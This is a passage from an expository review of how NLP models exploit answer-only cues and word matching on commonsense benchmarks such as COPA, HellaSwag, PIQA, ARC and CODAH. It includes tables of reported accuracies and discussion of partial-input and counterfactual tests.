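The twins were slightly harder for people. The workers' majority vote was correct on all 100 original items tested and on 97 of 100 items from the balanced set, where individual workers also agreed with each other less. In one tricky pair, "I received a package in the mail" becomes "I received someone's package in the mail", so the likely result changes from being curious to going to the post office.

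Only the training data changed. All the models below took the original 500-item test, and the figures are averages over three runs.

| Model | Training data | All items | Easy | Hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT | COPA (500 items) | 76.5% | 83.9% | 71.9% |
| BERT | Half of Balanced COPA (500) | 74.3% | 76.8% | 72.8% |
| BERT | Balanced COPA (1,000) | 74.5% | 74.7% | 74.4% |
| RoBERTa | COPA (500 items) | 87.7% | 91.6% | 85.3% |
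| RoBERTa | Half of Balanced COPA (500) | 86.1% | 87.4% | 85.4% |
| RoBERTa | Balanced COPA (1,000) | 89.0% | 88.9% | 89.0% |

After training on the full balanced set, both models did about equally well on easy and hard items. BERT lost its advantage on the easy items but was only two points worse overall. Kavumba and colleagues conclude that BERT relies on cues when they are available, but learns the task to a certain degree when they are not. This seems right, though "to a certain degree" is an important qualification. An accuracy of 74% on hard items is far above chance, and training on Balanced COPA could not have taught BERT a rule that depends on the options alone.

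It's less clear whether balancing the data improved what the models learned. When both training sets had 500 items, balancing raised accuracy on hard items by 0.9 points for BERT and 0.1 for RoBERTa, well within the variation between runs. The larger gains appeared only with twice as many training items. Balancing mostly removed the models' advantage on easy items.

Two further results support the conclusion that the models have learned something relevant. BERT's pretraining includes predicting whether one sentence follows another. Using only that ability, with no COPA training, the smaller version of BERT scored 66.4%, and it did about equally well on easy items (66.2%) and hard ones (66.7%). Kavumba and colleagues also found that a few of the most predictive words, such as "mother" and "went", influenced BERT's scores less after balanced training. They found no clear trend for RoBERTa.

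Niven and Kao had used the same remedy on the argument task and got the opposite result. They negated each claim, which makes the other assumption correct, and added these mirrored items to the test set. BERT, trained on the original items, then averaged 50%, with a best run of 53%. They concluded that BERT had learned nothing about understanding arguments.

Kavumba and colleagues offer two explanations for the difference. The argument task may be harder, since it needs both world knowledge and several steps of reasoning, whereas associations between words are enough to solve much of COPA. BERT is also known to handle negation badly, and the mirrored arguments depend on negation. If the second explanation is right, some of the fall to 50% comes from BERT's trouble with negation and not just from the loss of the cues. The first explanation also limits what Balanced COPA can show, because its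 twin items remove only the cues that lie in the options alone, and a model can still match the words of an option with the words of the premise.

### HellaSwag without the beginning of the story

COPA's cues were so weak that RoBERTa beat chance by less than ten points. The cues in HellaSwag, where a model picks the right ending for a description, are much stronger. In *What the HellaSwag?*, Chizhov, Nee and colleagues (2025) tested ten models on the 10,042 validation items, first with the description and then without it. When they removed the description, they kept only the opening words of the ending's sentence, such as "He", where the dataset supplies them.

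Most of these tests used likelihood scoring. For each ending, the model computes the average log-probability per token,

L = (1/T) × Σ log P(yₜ | all earlier tokens)

where yₜ is the token at position t and T is the number of tokens scored. The model's answer is the ending with the highest L. The two largest models, with 32 billion parameters each, also took the test by generation, in which they saw all four endings together and wrote down a number.

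On average across all the tests, 68% of predictions stayed the same when the description was removed. The table shows a selection of the results. Its answer-only accuracies are calculated from the published breakdown, so they are accurate to about one percentage point.

| Model and scoring | Accuracy with description | Answer-only accuracy | Predictions unchanged | Unchanged and correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
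| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B, likelihood | 42% | 32% | 65% | 26% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, likelihood | 62% | 47% | 69% | 43% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B, likelihood | 84% | 62% | 71% | 60% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B, generation | 92% | 70% | 70% | 67% |
| OLMo 2 32B, likelihood | 87% | 65% | 74% | 64% |
| OLMo 2 32B, generation | 86% | 50% | 50% | 45% |

Qwen scored 70% without the description, far above the 25% expected by chance. When HellaSwag came out in May 2019, the best model scored 47.3% with the full item.

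The 68% includes wrong answers that stayed the same, so it does not mean that models can solve 68% of HellaSwag without the description. For DeepSeek's small model, most of the unchanged predictions were wrong. Some overlap is also inevitable when a model is often right in both conditions. If Llama's choices with and without the description were otherwise unrelated, they would still match on about 36% of items. They matched on 69%, so the excess is large but smaller than the 68% suggests.

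The scoring method can also affect how much a model relies on the description. With the description, OLMo was about equally accurate under both methods, but without it, 74% of its predictions stayed the same under likelihood scoring and only 50% under generation. A likely reason is that a clumsy sentence gets a low probability whatever comes before it, so the description has less influence on which ending is chosen under likelihood scoring. Qwen shows no such difference, so this can't be the whole explanation.

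Models also tended to succeed on the same items. On 18% of the items, all ten chose the correct ending without the description, whereas ten models guessing independently would almost never all be right. At least one model was right on 75% of the items, compared with the 94% expected from independent guessing. The models evidently share preferences among the endings, and these preferences usually favour the gold answer but led every model to a distractor on a quarter of the items.

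### What gives the endings away

HellaSwag's gold endings come from human-written text and its distractors from a 2018 language model, so bad writing is an obvious suspect. Chizhov and colleagues had a newer language model check every validation item for errors. They used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the 2025 version of the paper and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash in a 2026 revision, *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*

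| Problem | Items, according to Claude | Items, according to Gemini |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Faulty grammar or typos in the gold ending | 6.1% | 24.1% |
| Faulty grammar or typos in at least one distractor | 39.4% | 68.6% |
| At least one nonsensical or implausible distractor | 84.5% | 85.1% |

The two models' estimates of how common the language errors are differ so much that neither is a reliable count. Both models flagged far more errors in distractors than in gold endings. Some of this gap is expected, because each item has three distractors and only one gold ending. But if each distractor were as likely to contain an error as a gold ending (24.1% by Gemini's count), and errors occurred independently, about 56% of items would have a faulty distractor. Gemini flagged one in 68.6% of items. For Claude, the expected figure is 17% and the flagged figure is 39.4%.

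The figure for implausible distractors is less reliable than it looks. Gemini had to flag only options that were incoherent in themselves, regardless of the description. When two people checked 100 items, Gemini's label matched the first person's on 79% of them and the second person's on 47%. The two people matched each other on only 40%, which is worse than chance, so people evidently don't share a definition of "implausible". Claude had also judged that 21.1% of items had more than one equally good ending. Chizhov and colleagues dropped this finding from further analysis because, when Gemini and the two people each listed such endings, their lists hardly overlapped.

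Still, accuracy varies with where the errors are. Llama 3.2 1B scored 62% overall, 65% on items with a language error in a distractor, and 52% on items with an error in the gold ending. These scores and Gemini's error count imply about 55% on items with no errors in the distractors. Language errors make a model less likely to choose an ending, whether it is right or wrong. Chizhov and colleagues report that this pattern is consistent across models, but it fades when the 32-billion-parameter models answer by generation. Qwen then scored 93% on items with an error in the gold ending, one point above its overall accuracy.

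Models also tend to favor longer endings when scored by average log-probability, because the first few tokens are hard to predict and later ones get easier as the context grows. Llama scored 72% when the gold ending was the longest of the four and 59% when a distractor was. In half of the items, the lengths of the endings differ by more than 17%. This length bias comes partly from the scoring and not only from the dataset, since adding up the log-probabilities instead of averaging them favors shorter endings.

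Contamination is another possible explanation, since a model that has memorised HellaSwag could recognise the right ending without the description. Chizhov and colleagues make two arguments against this as the main cause. First, memorising the answers would help a model to be right, but many of the predictions that stayed the same without the description were wrong. Second, if familiarity explained the results, the validation items with unchanged predictions should resemble their near-duplicates in HellaSwag's training set more closely than the other items do. They measured this resemblance and found no significant difference, either for models with public training data or for those with private data.

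The first argument works well for the smallest models, whose unchanged predictions were often wrong. It is weaker for Qwen, which generated its answers: 70% of its predictions were unchanged, and 67% were both unchanged and correct. The second argument concerns similar training items, so it can't rule out that a model had seen the validation items themselves. Bad distractors can explain much of the effect, but contamination may well add to it in the larger models.

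### Why WinoGrande falls to chance and PIQA does not

The revised paper applies a set of checks called BenCheck to four benchmarks, using Google's Gemma 3 12B. On HellaSwag, 58.8% of the model's predictions stayed the same without the description, which is lower than the average for the earlier models. On WinoGrande, accuracy without the sentence fell to chance, but on PIQA it stayed above chance.

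WinoGrande's options contain almost no information about the answer. They are two names or objects that both appear in the sentence, such as Robert and Samuel, and neither name indicates who had less time to get ready for school. Its makers also collected the items as twins with the same options but opposite answers, so a rule that ignores the sentence gets one twin right and the other wrong. Filtering later removed one twin from some pairs, and about a third of the remaining items have no twin, according to Sakaguchi and colleagues. This hardly helps a model that sees only the options, because they contain so little information.

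PIQA's options are complete instructions, which a model can often judge without knowing the goal. Bisk and colleagues asked workers to write a correct solution and then a "trick", a similar answer that would lead someone to make a mistake. In about 60% of items, the two differ by only one or two words. As a result, many distractors describe something that wouldn't work for any purpose. One item is about separating an egg yolk from the white with a water bottle. The correct answer is to squeeze the bottle, press it against the yolk and release, which creates suction. In the distractor, continuing to push creates the suction. A model that knows pushing doesn't create suction can pick the right answer without reading the goal.

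PIQA's score without the goal therefore seems to mix physical knowledge with cues from the writing. Gemma did better on PIQA items with grammatical errors in the distractors, as expected if errors help a model rule out distractors. But it also did better on items with errors in the gold answers, perhaps because the same items often have errors in both. PIQA's right and wrong solutions were already closely matched in length, and items that a model could solve from surface patterns were filtered out, so the remaining cues are probably subtler than HellaSwag's.

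The fourth benchmark, *Global PIQA* (2025), has the same two-option format, but researchers wrote its items from scratch in more than 100 languages. Their instructions were to make the two solutions as similar as possible and to avoid absurd distractors. Gemma's results again varied with grammatical errors in the options, but the main part of the benchmark has only 100 items per language, so a score near 50% has a margin of error of about ±10 points. Only three items had errors in the question. These results are too imprecise to establish whether the stricter instructions helped.

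Chance-level accuracy on an answer-only test is good evidence that WinoGrande's options don't give the answer away, but its sentences can still contain cues. In the unfiltered data, Sakaguchi and colleagues found items that matched flattering descriptions with favourably presented people. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* reports that many items that passed their filter are still easy to solve from correlations between words. An answer-only test can't detect cues like these because it removes the sentence that contains them.

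## When does matching words between question and answer pass for reasoning?

Matching words passes for reasoning when the option most closely associated with the question's words is also the one labeled correct. A program that uses only the fact that "barometer" often appears near "pressure" can correctly answer a question about what barometers measure, and it will score the same as a program that reasons from what a barometer is. Tests that show a model only the answer options can't detect this cue, because it depends on the question as well. Researchers have therefore measured how many items simple word-matching programs get right. They have also reworded items to see whether a trained model's choice depends on the wording.

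### Three kinds of word matching

The simplest form of word matching counts shared words. Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022), in *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?*, measure it as the share of an option's words that also appear in the question or its accompanying passage. Matching works best when the answer is in a text. Ho, Meissner and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Measuring and Mitigating Reasoning Shortcuts in Machine Reading Comprehension*, give the example of a question that asks what helps to determine whether a fault in rock is normal or thrust. One sentence of the passage repeats nearly all of the question's words and also contains the answer, "the key bed", so finding it requires no knowledge of geology. Most commonsense items have no passage to search, and the question words that reappear in one option often appear in all of them, so matching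 helps less.

The second kind compares meanings. A model turns each word or sentence into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and measures the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. "Car" and "automobile" have similar embeddings even though they are different words.

The third kind uses co-occurrence, which is how often two words appear near each other in a large body of text. "Candle" and "match" mean different things, but people often mention them together. The usual measure is pointwise mutual information, or PMI:

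PMI(x, y) = log [ p(x, y) / (p(x) × p(y)) ]

Here p(x, y) is the probability that x and y both appear in the same short stretch of text, and p(x) and p(y) are the probabilities of each appearing. PMI is zero if the words are unrelated and positive if they appear together more often than chance would predict. To score an option, a program averages the PMI of every pair of one question word and one option word.

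An invented item shows how this can go wrong. The premise is "The candle went out", and the question asks for the cause. The options are "Someone opened the door", which is the correct answer, and "Someone struck a match". Suppose "candle" appears in 1,000 of the million ten-word stretches in a body of text.

| Option word | Stretches containing it | Expected with "candle" by chance | Found with "candle" | PMI (base 2) |
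| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| opened | 4,000 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| door | 5,000 | 5 | 10 | 1 |
| struck | 1,000 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| match | 2,000 | 2 | 32 | 4 |

The door option averages 0.5 and the match option averages 3, so the program picks the match. This sum uses only one word from the premise to keep it short. Adding "went out" might not help, since people also write about matches going out.

*Commonsense Causal Reasoning between Short Texts* (Luo, Sha and colleagues, 2016) describes the same risk in a COPA item. Someone knocks on a neighbor's door, and the options are that the neighbor invites them in, which is the likely result, or that the neighbor left her house. "Knock" is associated with "invite" in the first option, but "door" is also associated with "house" in the second.

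### How far counting gets on COPA

COPA was designed to prevent word matching by making the wrong option close in meaning to the premise. Programs that count words still score clearly above chance (50%). The table gives results on COPA's 500 test items, with a margin of error of about four points either way.

| Method | Text used for counting | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PMI | Project Gutenberg books | 58.8% |
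| PMI | Web pages | 61.6% |
| PMI | 10 million personal stories | 65.4% |
| Causal strength | Web pages, all nearby words | 64.8% |
| Causal strength | Web pages, statements of cause only | 70.2% |
| Causal strength with phrases | Web pages, statements of cause only | 71.2% |

The best PMI result comes from *Commonsense Causal Reasoning Using Millions of Personal Stories* (Gordon, Bejan and Sagae, 2011), which used word counts from personal stories on weblogs. Its measure also accounts for word order. People tend to tell events in the order they happened, so the earlier word more often belongs to the cause.

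Luo and colleagues replaced nearness with explicit statements of cause. They searched about 1.6 billion web pages for 53 patterns such as "B because A". From a sentence saying that a storm caused damage, they recorded "storm" as a cause and "damage" as an effect. The version of their measure that scored 70.2% is

strength(i, j) = p(i as cause, j as effect) / (p(i as cause)^0.66 × p(j as effect))

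This would be the ratio inside the PMI formula if the exponent were 1 instead of 0.66. A variant that used ordinary co-occurrence on the same web pages scored 64.8%, so most of the improvement seems to come from the causal statements. Luo and colleagues also tried ConceptNet, the database of everyday facts behind CommonsenseQA. They found a match for only 23 of the 500 items and got 18 of those right.

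In *Handling Multiword Expressions in Causality Estimation* (2017), Sasaki, Takase and colleagues extended the same method to phrases. In one COPA item, a father shuts off the children's television, and the possible causes are that it was bedtime or that the children were watching cartoons. The link from "bedtime" to "shut" scores only 1.88, but the link from "bedtime" to "shut off" scores 13.7. Overall, their method answered just five more items correctly than that of Luo and colleagues, a difference that could easily be chance.

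The best counting program came within about five points of fine-tuned BERT's 76.5%, with no training on COPA beyond the choice of one setting. BERT's score on its own is therefore weak evidence that it did more than associate words. It's less clear that the counting programs used a shortcut, since a large collection of "B because A" sentences is also a record of what people believe about causes.

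### Removing the items that matching solves

If word matching solves many items, a benchmark's makers can remove them. Clark, Cowhey and colleagues (2018) did this in *Think you have Solved Question Answering?* with 7,787 multiple-choice science questions from school tests for children of about 8 to 13. Their benchmark, ARC, covers school science rather than everyday life, but the same filter applies just as well to commonsense items.

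They ran two programs on every question, both using the same 280 gigabytes of web text:

- The retrieval program searched for the question together with each option. It chose the option whose best-matching sentence got the highest score from the search engine, provided the sentence shared at least one significant word with the question and one with the option.
- The PMI program chose the option with the highest average PMI, counting words and short phrases within ten words of each other.

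The Challenge Set contains the 2,590 questions that both programs got wrong, and the other 5,197 became the Easy Set. "Which property of air does a barometer measure?" is an easy question because many web sentences say that barometers measure air pressure. A challenge question asks which property of a mineral one can determine just by looking at it. The answer is luster, but "mineral" appears unusually often with the distractors "mass" and "hardness".

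Based on the scores Clark and colleagues report for the two sets, the PMI program answered about 53% of all test questions correctly and the retrieval program about 50%, compared with 25% for guessing. The other programs they tried scored 36% to 63% on the Easy Set but only 20% to 27% on the Challenge Set. Most of these programs began by retrieving sentences similar to the question, so they shared a weakness with the filter.

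The filter has two side effects. First, some questions are in the Easy Set by luck. If two programs guessed independently among four options, at least one would be right on 44% of questions, so a question in that set may still require reasoning. Second, the options that the PMI and retrieval programs choose are almost always wrong in the Challenge Set, which is itself a cue. Anyone who ruled out those options and guessed among the rest would score between 33% and 50%. With a different collection of text, the retrieval program scored only 20.3% on the Challenge Set, significantly below chance. Clark and colleagues think this is probably because it tended to choose the same wrong options with both collections.

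Word matching can fail on a question even when the answer can be found in text. Clark and colleagues estimate that their collection of 14 million science sentences mentions knowledge relevant to 95% of the challenge questions. For example, the answer to a question about what would prompt an animal's fight-or-flight response is competition for food. Few sentences connect the two directly, but some describe competition as a threat and others say that threats trigger fight or flight. The simple programs had no way to combine such facts. Boratko, Padigela and colleagues (2018), in *A Systematic Classification of Knowledge, Reasoning, and Context within the ARC Dataset*, likewise found that the collection often contains enough supporting text even when simple retrieval returns irrelevant sentences.

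CommonsenseQA addresses word matching by using distractors related to the question's subject, which made the items much harder for BERT than random distractors did. If a question is about rivers and the distractors are random, usually only the correct answer has anything to do with rivers, so a model can find it by recognising the subject. That rules out very few options when the distractors are also related to rivers.

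In *On Commonsense Cues in BERT for Solving Commonsense Tasks*, Cui and colleagues used co-occurrence counts from a million Wikipedia documents to test whether word association gives away the answers in CommonsenseQA. The option that appeared most often with the question's main concept was correct in only 18.2% of items, slightly below the 20% expected from guessing. They conclude that superficial patterns alone can't solve the benchmark. The count doesn't support a claim that broad, because it covers only one concept per question. In the item about watching a river's water fall without getting wet, it includes "river" but not "standing", "falling" or "wet".

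### Do trained models match words?

Shinoda and colleagues tested which of two shortcuts BERT and RoBERTa learn more readily when both are available. They used two multiple-choice reading tests, RACE and ReClor, so their results apply only indirectly to commonsense items. One shortcut was to choose the option that shared the most words with the passage and question. The other relied on the word that best predicted the correct answer, which was "and" in RACE and "a" in ReClor.

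Shinoda and colleagues trained models on items that could be solved by either of two shortcuts: words shared between question and answer, or the single word "and". They then tested the models on items that only one of the shortcuts solved. Early in training, the models did better on items solved by shared words, but by the end they did better on those solved by "and". The researchers suggest that models like BERT may be able to detect shared words from the start, but need hundreds of training steps to learn that "and" is a useful cue in this dataset.

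They also measured how easy each shortcut is to learn. In this test, a model predicts the answers to each batch of items before training on it. The faster the model learns, the fewer bits it takes in total to encode the correct answers using its predictions. Random guessing on 3,000 four-option RACE items takes 6,000 bits. BERT needed about 520 bits when the single word gave the answer and 4,160 when shared words did.

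Finally, Shinoda and colleagues trained BERT on sets of 4,000 RACE items, varying the share of counterexamples, or items on which the shortcut fails. They looked for the share at which BERT did equally well on counterexamples and on items where the shortcut works. It was 80% for the single-word shortcut and 90% for the shared-words shortcut.

These figures look less extreme given the number of options. If shared words were unrelated to the answer, the shortcut would still be right on a quarter of four-option items, so 75% of items would be counterexamples. But when 90% are counterexamples, choosing the option with the most shared words is worse than guessing. BERT may start with a preference for shared words that the training data has to overcome, which would fit its behavior early in training. Or the items on which the shortcut works may be easier for other reasons.

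### Changing a word that matters

Another way to test a model is to change one word so that the correct answer reverses. *Evaluating Commonsense in Pre-trained Language Models* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) tested nine language models this way, including versions of GPT-2, BERT and RoBERTa, without fine-tuning them. Each model's answer was whichever of two sentences it gave the higher average log-probability per word. In one item, the choice is between "People usually like wealth" and "People hardly like wealth". Its partner item replaces "like" with "hate", which switches the correct answer from "usually" to "hardly".

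They wrote 75 such pairs for each of four kinds of change: adding words, deleting them, replacing them, and swapping two words. They counted a model as consistent on a pair if it got both items right or both wrong. Guessing would give 50%. For added, deleted and replaced words, every model scored below that, from 15% to 44%. For swapped words, scores ranged from 36% to 55%.

A consistency score below 50% means that a model tends to keep its choice when the correct answer changes. The largest version of RoBERTa was consistent on 29% of the pairs with added words and kept its choice on the other 71%, although it had scored 79% on the sensible-sentence test that some of these items came from. With 75 pairs, the margin of error is about eleven points, so chance could explain its 44% on pairs with replaced words but not its 29% on pairs with added words.

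A model that matches words would behave this way, because changing one word leaves most of a sentence's associations unchanged. But a model that handles words like "hardly" badly would make the same mistakes, whatever else it knew. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the models' common sense may be superficial. That seems fair for these models, though the test doesn't show that word matching is the reason.

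### Changing a word that shouldn't matter

Niu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *A Semantic-based Method for Unsupervised Commonsense Question Answering*, made the opposite change by replacing words with synonyms, which should not change the correct answer. They tested methods that had not been trained on the benchmark. The simplest uses GPT-2 to compute how probable each option is after the question. For every item that a method got right, an attack program called TextFooler searched for synonyms to substitute into the correct option that would make the method choose wrongly.

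| Method on COPA | Before the attack | After the attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probability of the option, given the question | 73.6% | 4.6% |
| The same, divided by the option's own probability | 74.6% | 16.2% |
| Votes by generated answers | 79.4% | 59.0% |

In successful attacks on the first method, TextFooler replaced 17% of the words in an option, which is usually a single word, since COPA's options average five words. The second method is close to PMI applied to whole sentences. Dividing by the option's own probability removes some of the penalty for rare words, which probably explains why this method held up slightly better.

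The fall to 4.6% overstates how fragile the first method would be in normal use. The attack searches for the most harmful synonym and never alters a wrong option, so accuracy can only go down. Some replacements may also have changed the meaning or sounded odd. Wording still mattered, but much less, in a gentler test from Niu and colleagues, which translated options into another language and back. Each method then ranked 80 options per item, including four versions of the correct answer. The ranks of those four had a standard deviation of 9.1 places under the first method and 4.1 under the voting method.

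In Niu and colleagues' voting method, GPT-2 writes 500 answers without seeing the options. Each generated answer then votes for each option with a weight of exp((c − 1)/0.1), where c is the cosine between their embeddings. A cosine of 0.8 gives a weight of 0.135 and a cosine of 0.5 gives only 0.007, so an answer counts very little toward an option with a different meaning. For an item in which a car ran out of gas, the generated answer "I had to park on a dead end road" gave a weight of 0.161 to the correct option, in which the driver is stranded on the road, and 0.008 to the option in which the driver picks up a hitchhiker.

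This method also relies on matching, but of meanings instead of exact words, so its greater resistance to synonyms is expected and isn't in itself evidence of reasoning. The knowledge has to come from GPT-2's answers, and human raters judged only 41% of a sample of those reasonable.

The models in these experiments date from 2018 and 2019, so the results don't measure how much current models rely on matching.

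### The links BERT uses

Cui and colleagues offer contrary evidence. They examined whether BERT answers CommonsenseQA by using the relation between the concept in the question and the concept in the answer, such as "bird" and "countryside". BERT has 144 attention heads, components that set how much each word affects the representation of every other word. If BERT uses the relation, attention from the answer to the question's main concept should be strong.

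In the best attention head, the answer's attention to the question concept was stronger than to any other question word in 46.8% of items before fine-tuning and 49.2% after, compared with an expected 10.5% for random weights. Only about 16% of the concept pairs in the test items also appear in the training items, so BERT must have learned most of these links in pretraining.

Cui and colleagues then identified which of the five options had the strongest link to the question's concept. In the top layer of the fine-tuned model, that option matched BERT's choice 45.9% of the time, averaged over the twelve heads, compared with 20% by chance. BERT was right on 21% of items when none of the twelve heads had its strongest link to the gold answer, and on all 36 items where all twelve did. Accuracy also fell faster when the researchers switched off heads starting with those whose links best tracked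 the answer.

This is good evidence that the links play a part in BERT's choices, but weaker evidence that BERT uses them as knowledge. CommonsenseQA gives the gold answer and at least two distractors the same ConceptNet relation to the question's concept, so knowing that bridges and waterfalls are both found on rivers isn't enough to determine which one keeps a person dry. If the link to "bridge" is stronger in that item, the rest of the question must have strengthened it. BERT may have combined the link with the other words to reach its answer, or the link may partly reflect a preference BERT formed in some other way.

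### When association is common sense

Cui and colleagues describe a link between a question concept and an answer concept as structured common sense, while Clark and colleagues use links between words to decide which questions are too easy. They disagree partly because they measure these links differently. Cui and colleagues use attention in BERT, which can depend on the whole question, unlike the pointwise mutual information (PMI) scores that Clark and colleagues use. But they also differ on whether an association counts as knowledge.

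Matching words surely passes for reasoning on some items. The barometer question asks for a fact, and "barometer" appears near "pressure" because people who know that fact have written it down. A child who answers correctly may be recalling the same pairing. Bedtime and shutting off the television are likewise associated because of what parents do in the evening. Removing such items makes a benchmark harder, but it also removes some of the knowledge the benchmark was supposed to test.

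Word association substitutes for reasoning when the answer depends on something the association leaves out. A match is closely associated with a candle, but the question in the invented item is why the candle went out. If the premise were "The candle began to burn", the match would be the right answer. A program that scores answers only by their association with "candle" would choose the match for both premises and be right only for the second, because it ignores what happened to the candle.

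Luo and colleagues used word counts to tell cause from effect in 894 pairs of words, such as wine and headache, and got the direction right for 80% of them. So a rule isn't necessarily a shortcut just because it comes from word statistics. A better test is whether the choice of answer changes when a decisive word changes and stays the same when a synonym replaces another word. The language models that Zhou and colleagues tested mostly kept the same answer when a decisive word changed, and choices based on GPT-2's probabilities changed when an attack replaced words with synonyms.

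## Does success without the question show that a model is not reasoning?

Success without the question doesn't show that a model isn't reasoning, because a model that can answer from the options alone may not do so when it also has the question. Many researchers still treat such success as a warning, because whatever lets a model pick the right option without the question is also there with it, and relying on that may be easier than understanding the question. Some answer-only success also takes real knowledge, such as knowing that pushing on a water bottle doesn't create suction.

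### Endings that contradict themselves

CODAH, a commonsense benchmark in the same format as SWAG, shows why a model's score from the answers alone is hard to interpret. Chen, D'Arcy and colleagues (2019) had people, mostly computer science students, write items that each consisted of an unfinished description and four possible endings. The students could see how a BERT model trained on SWAG answered each item, and they earned extra credit for fooling it. They earned the same credit again if the item also fooled a model trained on other students' items, which gave them a reason to avoid habits that a model could learn. The final dataset has 2,801 items, and people get 95.3% of them right.

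| Model, fine-tuned on CODAH | With the description | Endings only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BERT | 67.5% | 52.2% |
| GPT-1 | 62.3% | 53.4% |

Guessing would score 25%. Given only the endings, BERT kept 64% of its advantage over that baseline, and GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model, kept 76%. Chen and colleagues compare this to ruling out two of the four endings and guessing between the other two.

They offer two explanations. One is that the endings may contain artefacts, such as a typical length for correct answers. The other is that some distractors are absurd whatever came before them. In one, somebody picks up his phone to tell his mother he doesn't have his phone. In another, somebody celebrates a field goal by turning into a fish. Rejecting these takes common sense, as it does with SWAG's implausible endings.

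Chen and colleagues don't report how many distractors are like this, so we can't tell how much of the 52.2% each explanation accounts for. One comparison suggests that BERT learned a good deal from CODAH's own items. A BERT model trained only on SWAG scored 41.3% on CODAH with the full description, less than the CODAH-trained model scored without it. However, the students wrote their items to fool a SWAG-trained BERT, which alone would lower the 41.3%.

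### Does a model use the question when it has one?

Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, imagine a person learning a task from examples that make cheating possible. The learner has to cheat if a teacher hides part of every example, but may still learn to do the task properly if shown the whole example.

One study examined this question by testing RoBERTa on natural language inference, where a model judges whether one sentence follows from another. RoBERTa labeled 70% of items correctly from the second sentence alone and 91% from both. On a related task, where the model judges whether a new sentence makes a claim more or less likely, it scored 65% from the new sentence alone and 82% from the full input.

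Srikanth and Rudinger then picked items that a limited model had got right. The limited model either received only the last sentence or treated the whole item as a loose collection of words and short phrases. They kept the last sentence and rewrote the context so that the correct label changed. In one item, a girl in a pink hat walks an ox through a green field, which contradicts the last sentence, that she is riding her ox in a desert. In the edited version, the ox carries her through the Sahara, so the last sentence is true. A model that relied only on the last sentence would keep its label and get the edited item wrong.

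RoBERTa got about 73% of the 300 edited inference items right, and about 75% of 300 edited items from the related task. A model that ignored most word order scored only 16% and 24%. RoBERTa clearly used the context, even though its training data was full of cues.

The claim "but they don't" is still too strong for these results. RoBERTa got about a quarter of the edited items wrong, compared with 9% of ordinary inference items. When an edit changed the right label from "neutral" to "follows", its accuracy was 42%, though on only 50 items. The edits may also have made some items ambiguous, since the two researchers didn't always agree on the new label.

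Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, ran a larger test without rewriting any items. They replaced one part of an item with the same part of another item chosen at random, so that the two parts were unrelated. A model that uses both parts should then switch to an answer such as "neutral" or "no answer". They defined a model's attentiveness as the share of its predictions that change.

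Attentiveness depended mainly on the dataset. Fine-tuned models were 47% to 82% attentive on MNLI, which has strong cues in the second sentence, and 97% to 100% attentive on RTE, a smaller inference dataset with weaker cues. But on three reading-comprehension datasets, models were over 95% attentive even though part of the input was enough to beat the baseline by 32 to 71 points. Models were therefore usually attentive when cues were weak, but strong cues were a poor predictor of whether a model would be attentive.

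Elazar and colleagues tested GPT-3 without fine-tuning and found that it became less attentive as they gave it more solved examples. On MNLI, its attentiveness fell from 93% with no examples to 62% with three sets of them, while its accuracy rose. GPT-3 may have learned the cue from the examples along with the task.

Neither study used a multiple-choice commonsense test. Balepur and Rudinger (2024) come closer in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, which uses items from six datasets, including CommonsenseQA, PIQA and Social IQA. They searched 7,611 items for pairs in which each item's gold answer means the same as a distractor in the other. For example, one question might have the answer "the rain" and the distractor "the sun", and another the reverse, so both can be given the same two options. They found 820 twin items this way, without writing new ones.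 As with Balanced COPA, a model that ignores the question scores exactly 50%.

They ranked 12 large language models by accuracy on the original items and again on the twins. A model whose rank depended on cues in the options should drop in the second ranking. The two rankings hardly differed. Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.88 with five solved examples in the prompt and 0.91 with ten. Twelve models form 66 pairs, so a τ of 0.88 means that about four pairs switched order.

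This is good evidence that no model relied on cues far more than the others. It can't show that none of them relied on cues, because the ranking would stay the same if cues raised the accuracy of all 12 by a similar amount. The accuracies are also hard to compare, since the twins have two options and the original items have up to eight.

### Using the whole item can still be a shortcut

A model can respond to the question and still not reason about it. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, demonstrate this by planting code words in an inference dataset. The first sentence of each pair gets A, C or E, and the second gets B, D or F. Together they determine the label:

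| | B | D | F |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **A** | follows | neutral | contradicts |
| **C** | contradicts | follows | neutral |
| **E** | neutral | contradicts | follows |

Each row and each column contains every label once, so one code word alone gives no information about the label. If the items contain nothing but these code words, a model can only guess when given one half, but it can score 100% when given both by memorising nine combinations. Its answer would also change whenever the context's code word changed, which could be mistaken for careful reading of the context. A partial-input test would not reveal any problem with the dataset.

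Feng and colleagues looked for a natural version of this in the inference dataset SNLI. BERT scored 70.1% when given only the second sentence of each pair and 74.6% when also given the last noun of the first. That gain equals 15% of the items it had been getting wrong. For instance, it learned that "The young boy is crying" probably contradicts a sentence ending in "camera", because people in the training sentences smile at cameras.

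They call this an artefact because the extra word looks useless to a person. That seems debatable, since people tend to smile at cameras. Either way, the gain comes from combining the two sentences, so a test on the second sentence alone would miss it, just as an answer-only test misses word matching.

### What do language models do when the question is missing?

Fine-tuned models can learn a dataset's cues from thousands of training items. Large language models can often answer without seeing the question, even when given only a few solved examples or none. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, tested four of these models without the question on HellaSwag, ARC's science questions and MMLU, a test of academic subjects. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, the model scored higher than it would have by always choosing the most common answer.

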